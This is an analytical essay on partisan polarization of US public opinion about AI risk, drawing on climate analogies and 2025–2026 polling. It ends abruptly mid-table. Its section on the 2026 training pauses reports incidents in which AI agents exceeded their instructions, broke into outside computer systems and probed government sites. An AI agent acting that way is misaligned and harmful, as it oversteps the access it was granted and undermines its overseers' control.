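Many American conservatives doubt both climate change and evolution. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that exposure to the news is perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but makes no difference to their doubts about evolution. If general hostility to science explained both, exposure to the news should matter about equally for each. Tesler also compared periods and countries with different amounts of political argument about the climate and ran experiments, and all three kinds of evidence pointed to the influence of political leaders. Three such results are harder to explain away than one correlation over time.

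*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) likewise concludes that political leaders often harden people's attitudes. But none of this establishes whether leaders or the public moved first. To find out, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly, beginning before either party had taken a position. They could then see whether people changed their views of the risk to match their party's or already held those views when the party adopted them.

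### The risk, the remedy or the messenger?

People can associate one party with the belief that a risk is serious, with a particular policy for dealing with it, or with the person giving the warning. A listener may reject any one of these and accept the others, so a partisan dispute about a risk may not be about whether the risk exists.

In the case of HPV, the public never divided much over whether cervical cancer was dangerous. Kahan and Landrum report that groups representing the religious right had promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as states didn't make it compulsory. They accepted the danger and objected only to a mandate, which Merck then promoted through a group that religious conservatives already distrusted.

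The dispute could also reduce trust in messengers who had not joined it. The Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine* describes a 2010 experiment by Sarah Gollust and colleagues in which reading about political conflict reduced people's usual confidence in public health experts. The controversy also weakened support for the mandates.

The Zika experiment had nearly the opposite result. The stories changed how worried people were about the virus but did not detectably change their support for measures against it, such as developing a vaccine. Kahan and his co-authors suspect that repeated exposure would have changed attitudes to policy too. They also point out that support was already so high that a change would have been hard to detect.

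A dispute about the remedy can easily spread to the risk itself. In the geoengineering experiment, the remedy people had just read about affected how convincing they found the evidence of global warming. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a dispute about the messenger can also spread to the risk.

The distinction matters for an AI developer that wants to warn the public. Conservatives who object only to federal licensing may still believe a company that pauses voluntarily and asks for no new law. If they distrust the company itself, they might accept the same findings from an independent laboratory. Changing the policy or the messenger may help less once concern about AI has become a sign of belonging to the other party.

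Pollsters can tell these situations apart only if they ask about the risk and the remedy separately. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans call a risk serious, but 70% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support licensing. The parties agree about the risk but are divided over the remedy. A poll that asked only about licensing would find a 35-point gap, and a journalist could easily report that Republicans weren't worried.

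## How partisan are American views of AI risk?

American views of AI risk are only mildly partisan so far. Majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, and majorities of both want more regulation. Republicans and Democrats differ more over what the government should do, especially if acting means falling behind China, and their opinions of some AI companies have begun to differ too.

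### Worry about the risk

The best-known evidence of agreement between the parties is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, conducted from June 9 to 15, 2025. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. These figures count independents with the party they leaned toward.

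Before this tie, Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. Between 2023 and 2025, the Republican figure fell 9 points, which implies it was about 59% in 2023, while the Democratic figure rose from 46% to 51%. These opposite shifts closed a gap of roughly 13 points, so the 2025 tie may show two trends crossing rather than a stable consensus.

The change of president from Joe Biden in 2023 to Donald Trump in 2025 could explain part of this, since people may worry less about a technology when their own side supervises it. In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults from March 24 to 30, 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. If that is the main reason, Republican worry should return under a Democratic president. But Democrats' concern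 also rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president, so the change of president doesn't explain everything.

Pew's question is also very broad. Someone can feel uneasy about chatbots in schools without having thought about an AI system that escapes human control. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked about something closer to that danger in a poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. About 8 in 10 adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The shares were similar among Democrats and Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

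Yet in the same poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The two results are compatible, since people asked about speed may weigh the danger against the reasons for hurrying. The parties differed more on one such reason, competition with other countries. A Republican who fears losing control of AI but fears China more could reasonably say the pace is about right.

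The answer "too fast" also doesn't show what people are afraid of. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

Other polls asked more directly about catastrophe. In a Politico poll published in mid-September 2026, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published two days later, likewise found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. These results cover the whole public, but a total as high as Politico's 63% limits how far the parties can differ. If 80% of Democrats saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, about 46% of an equal number of Republicans would have to agree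 for the average to reach 63%.

### Some dangers divide the parties more than others

The size of the partisan gap depends a good deal on which danger the pollster names. Between June 16 and July 19, 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults what impact AI would have on each of six areas over the next 10 years. The table shows the percentages who expected a negative impact, as reported in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

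| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Personal privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |

The parties disagree most about the environment, which divided them long before data centers became a concern. The gap there is also larger than in any of the seven other areas Annenberg covered in an earlier survey, including the economy, mental health and competition with China. This resembles the Zika experiment, in which a story linking the virus to global warming divided readers more than a plain health story did. A warning about AI's electricity use would probably divide Americans more than a warning about children or privacy.

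But Democrats are more pessimistic in all six rows, so environmental politics doesn't fully explain the gap. Republicans aren't very optimistic either. Only 7% expected AI to be good for personal privacy and data security.

### Rules, and the price of slowing down

The parties come closest to agreement when a question asks about safety in general terms. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) asked 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18 whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public over promoting innovation. In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Large majorities of both parties chose the cautious answer in both polls.

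Republicans and Democrats are further apart over how much more the government should do. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In a six-day poll ending October 5, 2026, Reuters/Ipsos asked registered voters about stricter rules and limits on building data centers. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes the poll's main finding, that most voters want new regulations. A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), gives the results by party.

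| Position, and when people were asked | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before innovation (May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (2025) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly (October 2026) | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
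| Limit the construction of data centers (October 2026) | 69% | 43% | 26 |

Support is weaker among Republicans in every row, but a majority of them are in favor in all but the last. The smaller gaps may partly reflect easy questions, since few people want to tell an interviewer that innovation matters more than protecting the public. Gallup notes that only 9% chose faster development with fewer safety rules on its question, which leaves little room for a party gap.

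Advocacy groups find similar agreement, though they have an interest in finding it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on June 10 and 11, in which majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The poll also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but it would be surprising if many people opposed one, since it seems to have little downside.

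Support for caution is weaker when the question mentions a drawback. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News that they preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). The careful option mentioned managing risks, but not that China might pull ahead as a result. The Politico poll of September 2026 did mention falling behind, and Americans split over whether that was acceptable in order to reduce the risk. According to Goddard's summary, Trump's voters are especially likely to care about keeping the lead.

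Politico's *Poll* (2026), an earlier survey from May, found that Trump voters who identified with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement split 42% to 42% between safety and beating China. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the government to leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow.

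A Trump voter can believe everything an AI developer says about the danger and still oppose its pause, because Chinese laboratories might keep working. That position is easy to defend to a neutral listener, which makes it more durable than the claim that the danger is a hoax.

Foreign policy attitudes also seem to explain some of this. In the May Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. Many treaties would divide the parties in the same way. But an international agreement is the obvious answer to the objection about China, so most Republicans start out disliking the remedy that would make a slowdown safer.

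### Companies that lean Republican

Americans may have begun to associate the AI industry with the Republican Party. The Harris Poll scores the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America every year for the news site Axios. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the difference was 12 points, according to Axios. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened.

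Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Earlier in 2026, it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The gap may be small despite this public fight because most Republicans didn't hear about it, or because those who admired Anthropic for it offset those who turned against the company. We can't tell which from the reputation score.

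The Washington Times (2026) connects the shift to an administration that favors deregulation and rapid AI development. That is plausible for OpenAI, but the Harris Poll measures general reputation, not source credibility. A Republican may think well of OpenAI because it is a successful American business and still ignore its opinion on catastrophic risk.

Polls find low trust in companies' handling of AI. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group that opposed blocking state AI laws, polled 2,257 people on November 24 and 25 and found that 78% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 58% of Republicans distrusted AI companies on safety. Gallup reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier, with Republicans still the most trusting group. A developer's warning therefore faces a credibility problem in both parties, which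 may be worse among the Democrats who are most inclined to agree that AI is dangerous.

That distrust doesn't necessarily weaken a company's warning. It makes the warning more credible if people expect the companies to hide dangers, and less credible if people expect them to exaggerate. Poll questions about general trust don't measure which of these people expect.

Many people have no firm opinion of the individuals who would deliver such a warning. In *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), a December 2025 survey of 1,800 adults by Tech Oversight, another advocacy group, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Their first strong impression of him could easily come from a politician.

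### Does either party own the issue?

Polls differ on which party the public prefers on AI. Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters from April 17 to 20, 2026, and found that 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports that a *New York Times*/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small advantage. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% among registered voters. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also found a large Democratic advantage that month.

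Some of the confusion comes from the answers the polls offered. Almost everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party. The AP-NORC poll let people say that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, and 39% did, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. In Quinnipiac's poll, 16% had no opinion about AI, compared with 4% to 6% on the six other issues it asked about. Voters who hardly connect AI with either party may name the one they like better when asked to choose, and the Democrats led the race for the House by 12 points in the same poll.

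Questions that name Trump divide people far more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey that asked 1,330 adult citizens, from February 17 to March 20, 2026, whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job as president than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better, and 22% of each party said the two would have done about the same. That 65-point gap between the parties was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

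The researchers present this as a sign of how little AI has polarized the public, but it can also be read less optimistically. In the same survey, the gap over whether the government had done too little was 24 points. The two questions measure different things, and the one about Harris largely tests party loyalty. Still, most partisans already had an answer ready when asked about AI regulation in terms of her and Trump.

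### Has opinion moved during 2026?

Comparing polls by different organizations is a poor way to detect change because their wording and recruitment methods differ. Annenberg asked mostly the same people the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026, and 1,241 people took part both times. The table shows both sets of results.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
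| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | 24 → 22 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% | 7 → 5 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | 18 → 15 |

None of the gaps widened. Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so the two parties clearly updated in parallel. Annenberg estimates the overall rise at 11.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 17, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Evidently Republicans could turn against something Trump was promoting before their party did. But a local data center is an unusually concrete threat, and people may rely more on their neighbors and electricity bills to judge it than they would to judge a forecast about superhuman AI.

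The survey could have missed a change of 2 or 3 points in the party gaps. With 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans in the summer wave, each party's percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points. Interviewing the same people twice makes the comparison between waves more precise than that margin implies, but a change that small would still be hard to detect.

Timing is a bigger limitation. The second wave ended on July 19, before the developers' pauses and Trump's public opposition to a slowdown. In an Economist/YouGov poll from July 25 to 27, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC figures two months later were 76% and 54%. Taken at face value, the gap grew from 12 points to 22 as Trump rejected a slowdown, mostly because more Democrats became worried.

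Two polls by different organizations can't establish that. But if Trump's opposition had persuaded his supporters that AI was under control, the Republican figure should have dropped by more than 2 points. A widening that comes from Democrats would fit better with people reacting against the other party's leader. Overall concern was also rising before any of this. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

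### Politicians who disagree with their own side

Voters receive mixed signals because politicians in both parties disagree among themselves. Trump has supported AI and building data centers as essential to American competitiveness. In the fall of 2026, he announced that several large developers had agreed to follow voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements specified no penalty for breaking them. His ally Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist with a large following on the populist right, wants the federal government to act, as does Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont.

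Republicans were divided over AI regulation before the arguments of 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing a provision from Trump's budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican from Tennessee, sponsored the amendment. Later that year Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often attacks technology companies, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing that developers submit advanced systems to government testing before release. Republican leaders still tried again to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill.

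Some of these critics object to companies that harm children or replace workers, and others want to protect states' right to make their own laws. Only some are mainly worried about AI escaping human control. A Republican voter who hears from Hawley that AI companies can't be trusted may become more willing to regulate them and less willing to believe their warnings.

Democrats also disagree among themselves, mostly about how far to restrict an industry important to some of their states. In 2024, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, had also opposed it. About 80% of Democratic voters want more regulation, so they seem less divided than Republican voters.

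Some Republican voters are also dissatisfied with Trump on this issue. A third of Republicans in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll thought his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 26% of registered voters in the November poll approved of his handling of AI.

This may matter less than it seems, because people can disagree with a leader about a subject they rarely think about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about advanced AI, says that AI isn't the issue most Americans care about most, and that it shouldn't be. A Republican who is annoyed with Trump over AI but agrees with him about immigration has no pressing reason to choose between the two issues.

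### What happens when a leader takes a side?

It is hard to find a published experiment that randomly assigns people to learn where a party leader stands on AI risk, or attributes the same warning about AI to politicians from different parties. This is a serious gap, because polls taken while party leaders send mixed signals can't show how voters would respond if the signals became clear.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025, on proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Participants were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties still favored all five domestic proposals. Support for regulation therefore seems to withstand a good argument against it. It may not withstand the same argument from Trump, since party cues have often moved opinion more than arguments have.

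Researchers could run a good experiment with Sanders and Bannon without making anything up. They could write one paragraph in favor of federal action on AI that both men would endorse, and randomly attribute it to Sanders, Bannon, both or nobody. Half of each group would also read that Trump opposes slowing down. Among Republicans, the difference between the responses to Bannon and to Sanders would show how much the speaker matters. Comparing Republicans who read about Trump with those who didn't would show whether his opposition cancels the paragraph's effect or only outweighs it. Asking whether Bannon is still a real conservative could detect whether Republicans are starting to reject him as one of their own.

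The researchers would need to ask separately how dangerous people think AI is and whether they support regulating it. Trump's opposition would probably lower Republicans' support for regulation more than their estimate of the danger, because many of his voters already fear AI and also want to beat China.

### Is this another climate change?

AI risk seems to divide Republicans, while most Democrats are on the same side. It does not yet resemble climate change, where Republicans became much more skeptical of the science after prominent Democrats adopted the cause.

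The more partisan an opinion is, the more knowing someone's party helps in guessing it. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, guessing that everyone thinks AI is developing too fast would be right 65% of the time, based on the AP-NORC poll. Knowing each person's party wouldn't improve the guesses, because "too fast" is the better guess for both parties. On Annenberg's question about Harris and Trump, the best single guess for the same group is that a person doesn't think Harris would have done better, which would be right about 60% of the time. Knowing each person's party raises that to about 83%.

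Limits on data centers fall in between. Guessing that everyone supports them would be right 56% of the time, and knowing each person's party would raise that to at most 63%. The test is crude, since it treats a party that splits 54 to 46 the same as one that is nearly unanimous. But it shows what matters most for a warning, which is that worry about AI is currently common among Republicans, so believing that AI is dangerous doesn't mark anyone as a Democrat.

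The agreement has weak points. Republicans' concern in Pew's surveys fell while Democrats' rose, the leader of one party opposes slowing down, and the gap over pace may have grown in the fall of 2026. Many people also lack firm opinions about the companies and their executives, so their views could change quickly. Answers to the question about human control would give the best early warning. Republicans can say that AI is developing at the right speed, or that regulation goes too far, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they think it is. But if they also stopped wanting the government to keep AI under human control while Democrats still did, the parties would be divided over the risk itself.

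## What do the AI slowdown calls and pauses of 2026 show?

The slowdown calls and pauses of 2026 show much about how politicians react to a warning from AI companies, but very little about whether a pause persuades the public. Between mid-August and late September, two leading developers disclosed that they had stopped some of their work, the heads of several companies called for a slower pace, and the president rejected the idea. These events were so close together that the polls can't separate their effects.

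### From a partial pause to a president's refusal

The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) went beyond their instructions and in some cases got into outside computer systems. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the newest models OpenAI planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

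Anthropic seemed at first to disagree. Four days earlier, it had said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But around the start of September, it disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following incidents reported in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two companies' accounts.

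The public argument began in September, when Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading developers to slow down together. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

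Trump rejected the idea the next day. In Ireland, he complained to reporters of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On September 14 he wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. He had dismissed fears of human extinction on September 10, before Amodei's essay appeared, so he wasn't simply reacting to the companies.

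OpenAI then paused training again. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) dates the incident behind the second pause to September 20 and the announcement to September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On September 28, a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Trump had not changed his mind, and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" in remarks that Condon reported alongside news of the second pause.

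### What did the companies give up?

Most of what the companies did in September was talk. A company gives up almost nothing by publishing an essay or agreeing with one on social media. On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This change of position is mildly informative, but it didn't stop any work.

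The most concrete promise in Amodei's essay was to give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this immediately and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. The promise is risky because outsiders with that much access might find something embarrassing, but it is a small sacrifice compared with halting a training run.

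OpenAI's pauses were more expensive. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. It does not plan to pass that expense on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. After the September incident, it decided to abandon the training run involved and start again, so it could not recover the computing already used on that run. It also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it worked on safety.

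A skeptic could find another reason for nearly all of this. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) is openly doubtful. ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to other businesses kept running, so the pauses didn't interrupt sales. Earlier in September, OpenAI had been so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so pausing some training might have freed chips for paying customers. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to delay a share sale, since its investors were reportedly disappointed with quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion.

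Those revenue figures come from 刘 (2026), *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, which also collects internet users' reactions to the August pause. Some thought it was marketing. One wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders can't tell the difference. None of them had evidence that OpenAI was lying, but on Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people need only a respectable-sounding excuse to believe what they want, and these suspicions provide one.

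The incidents made the pauses less informative about what the companies believe. Similarly, people don't conclude that an airline has doubts about flying when it grounds a plane with a cracked wing. To illustrate with made-up numbers, after one of its agents gets loose, a company that thinks AI could be catastrophic might pause 90% of the time, and a company worried only about lawsuits might pause 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is just 1.2. If nothing had gone wrong, the chances might be 10% and 1%, a ratio of 10.

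An incident can still make people afraid of the technology, and hearing that the company stopped work may convince them that the incident was serious. But a pause after an incident is different from one the company had no immediate need to make. Roon, a commentator who many believe is an OpenAI researcher, made the same complaint when he welcomed the pauses, writing that next time the companies should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

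People also had little chance to watch the companies give up more as the earlier pauses went on, because OpenAI announced its first pause after the two weeks had ended and Anthropic also disclosed its own afterward. OpenAI announced its second pause while it was still under way. Coxon's resignation was closer to a sacrifice made as a warning, since he gave up his job and immediately said why. However, he was warning about the companies as well as the technology, so people who believed him had a reason to trust the companies less.

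### Self-interest, China and exaggeration

The leading critics accused the companies of serving themselves, helping China or exaggerating the danger. A bigger sacrifice by the companies would help counter only the first accusation.

| Objection | Who raised it | Would a longer and costlier pause answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The companies are serving themselves | Sacks, Vance | Partly, because a large loss is harder to explain as a business strategy |
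| Slowing down helps China | Trump | No, because it would give Chinese developers more time to catch up |
| The danger is exaggerated | Trump, Huang | No, because a company can be sincere and wrong |
| The companies are helping the Democrats | None of these critics said so openly | Probably not, because people make sacrifices for political causes |

David Sacks, an investor and former chief AI adviser to Trump, made the most detailed case that the calls were self-interested. On September 13 he accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He also said the companies feared being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Vice President JD Vance said it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse" when technology companies begged the government to regulate them (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026)).

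The charge of regulatory capture is reasonable, because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. OpenAI tried to avoid this by proposing rules only for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems, not for startups. That makes capture a weaker explanation, though a new company that caught up with the leaders would still face the rules.

Sacks's point about lawsuits implicitly concedes part of the warning, because a company has to fear liability for a cyberattack only if its models could help cause one. He also said he would support a company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, as long as it would "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He objected to the proposed rules and to the companies' claim to be acting unselfishly, but not to a voluntary pause, so a poll that recorded him as simply against slowing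 down would be misleading.

Trump took the opposite view of the companies' interests. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the whole thing "a hoax". People usually infer that speakers who argue against their own interest mean what they say, but Trump treated it as grounds for suspicion. He and Sacks can't both be right about whether strict rules would ruin the companies or entrench them, but a listener looking for a reason to dismiss the warning could use either argument.

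This may be motivated reasoning, but both men had policies to defend. In Little and Nunnari's experiments, having to argue a case distorted people's judgment more clearly than partisanship did.

Amodei had already answered the argument about China, saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little advantage. Altman said that competitive pressure on America didn't justify recklessness. Trump's argument is strong for people who share his priorities, but fewer do than one might expect. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly less than half of adults thought competing with China should be a highly important goal for the government's AI policy, far fewer than said the same about keeping AI under human control.

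Trump said flatly that robots would not take over the world during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, who also considers the risks overblown. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells AI chips and might sell fewer of them in a slowdown, so critics who questioned the AI companies' motives could have questioned his too.

### Did anyone call the companies Democrats?

In their widely quoted replies of September 13 and 14, Trump, Vance and Sacks did not openly describe the companies as Democratic. Trump did not link his "negative forces" to a party, and he said the conspiracy benefited China. Musk's agreement may have made a partisan accusation awkward, since he had spent heavily to help elect Trump in 2024. Anthropic was an easier target because it had fought the administration earlier over surveillance and weapons, but some of the companies now calling for a slowdown had no such history.

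That is somewhat encouraging, because the warning's best-known opponents had not yet explicitly linked it to a party. However, Trump did suggest that the people behind it were helping a foreign rival. His supporters could feel that agreeing with Altman would be disloyal even if they don't think Altman is a Democrat.

The companies could also become associated with a party because of who supports them. On September 13, Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for decisive action to slow down AI and added that the companies' own chief executives had acknowledged the need for it. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes House Democrats meeting privately to discuss AI and Barack Obama urging future presidential candidates to prepare a plan. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, support like this can turn Republicans against a warning even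 when no Republican leader attacks it. The companies may find this hard to avoid, because they asked Congress for help and more Democrats than Republicans offered it.

There were exceptions. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were both due to speak at the same AI conference in Washington. Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in the week before Trump's remarks, which suggests he took the danger seriously without thinking well of the company. That might be a good outcome for a developer. It needs Republicans to believe the technology is dangerous, and they can believe that while distrusting the people who build it.

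### Why the polls can't isolate a pause

The best polling evidence would come from one pollster asking the same question just before August 18 and again in October, with the answers broken down by party. Published comparisons like that are hard to find. The Economist/YouGov polls come closest. In their May poll, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Results by party exist for July. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken from September 18 to 21. Because that poll asked a different question, subtracting the earlier figures from its results would be meaningless.

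Comparing results from different pollsters is even more misleading. After the 71% in May, a September survey found that about half of registered voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*), and an AP-NORC poll later that month found that 64% of adults did. Treating these figures as a series would wrongly suggest that worry fell sharply over the summer and then recovered within weeks.

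The party gap is just as unstable. YouGov found a gap of 24 points over how serious the risks are. Shortly before, *Trump and AI* (2026), another pollster's survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked whether people put safety or innovation first. The gap was only 7 points, as 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety. Both polls could be right, since someone can put safety first without thinking that the risks are very serious.

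Even a perfect pair of polls from one organization could not show how much the pauses changed public concern. If concern rose by 6 points between August and October, the incidents might have caused the whole rise, or they might have added 4 points and the pauses 5, while Trump's rejection took away 3. Nearly everyone who heard about a pause also heard why it happened, so no group experienced one without the other. The midterm election campaign was also under way and might have affected concern.

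A wider gap between the parties in October could have been an earlier trend continuing. In the Harris Poll survey that Axios published in May, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

A poll from those weeks also can't show how Republicans respond once they know that Trump opposes a slowdown, because many apparently didn't know. In *Trump and AI*, taken just after he spoke of a conspiracy, 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. Trump caused some of this confusion himself. He had also said that guardrails were possible, and later that month he agreed with China's president to share information about AI's dangers. If Republicans stayed worried, they might have done so despite knowing of his opposition, or they might just not have noticed it.

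### Did people believe the companies' motives?

Nobody seems to have published a poll asking Americans whether they believed the companies' reasons for slowing down. In the closest poll, taken in May 2026, before the pauses, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why AI companies were encouraging people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they also wanted to advance science and medicine or to make everyday tasks simpler.

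It isn't obvious how people with these views would interpret a pause. Someone who thinks OpenAI wants power might suspect it of pausing to win favorable rules, or might be impressed that such a company had stopped at all. A survey question would have to be about the pause itself, and ideally would let people choose more than one reason, since a company might pause to avoid both a catastrophe and a lawsuit.

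A more hopeful sign comes from *FOCUS POLL*, a May 2026 survey in which the consultancy Slingshot Strategies let people describe AI companies in their own words. Respondents across party lines praised Anthropic's stand on surveillance and weapons, and some took the company's subsequent blacklisting as proof that it had been right. So a company can apparently earn respect from members of both parties by sticking to a principle when doing so hurts it, even if that means defying a Republican administration. But a consultancy's selection of comments can't show how common that reaction was. Opposing surveillance of Americans is also an easy position to applaud, and people can admire Anthropic for it without worrying more about AI.

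### An average can hide a split

Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 70% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans think AI is dangerous. A developer then pauses. The table shows three ways opinion might respond, with illustrative numbers.

| Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans | Average change | Gap afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
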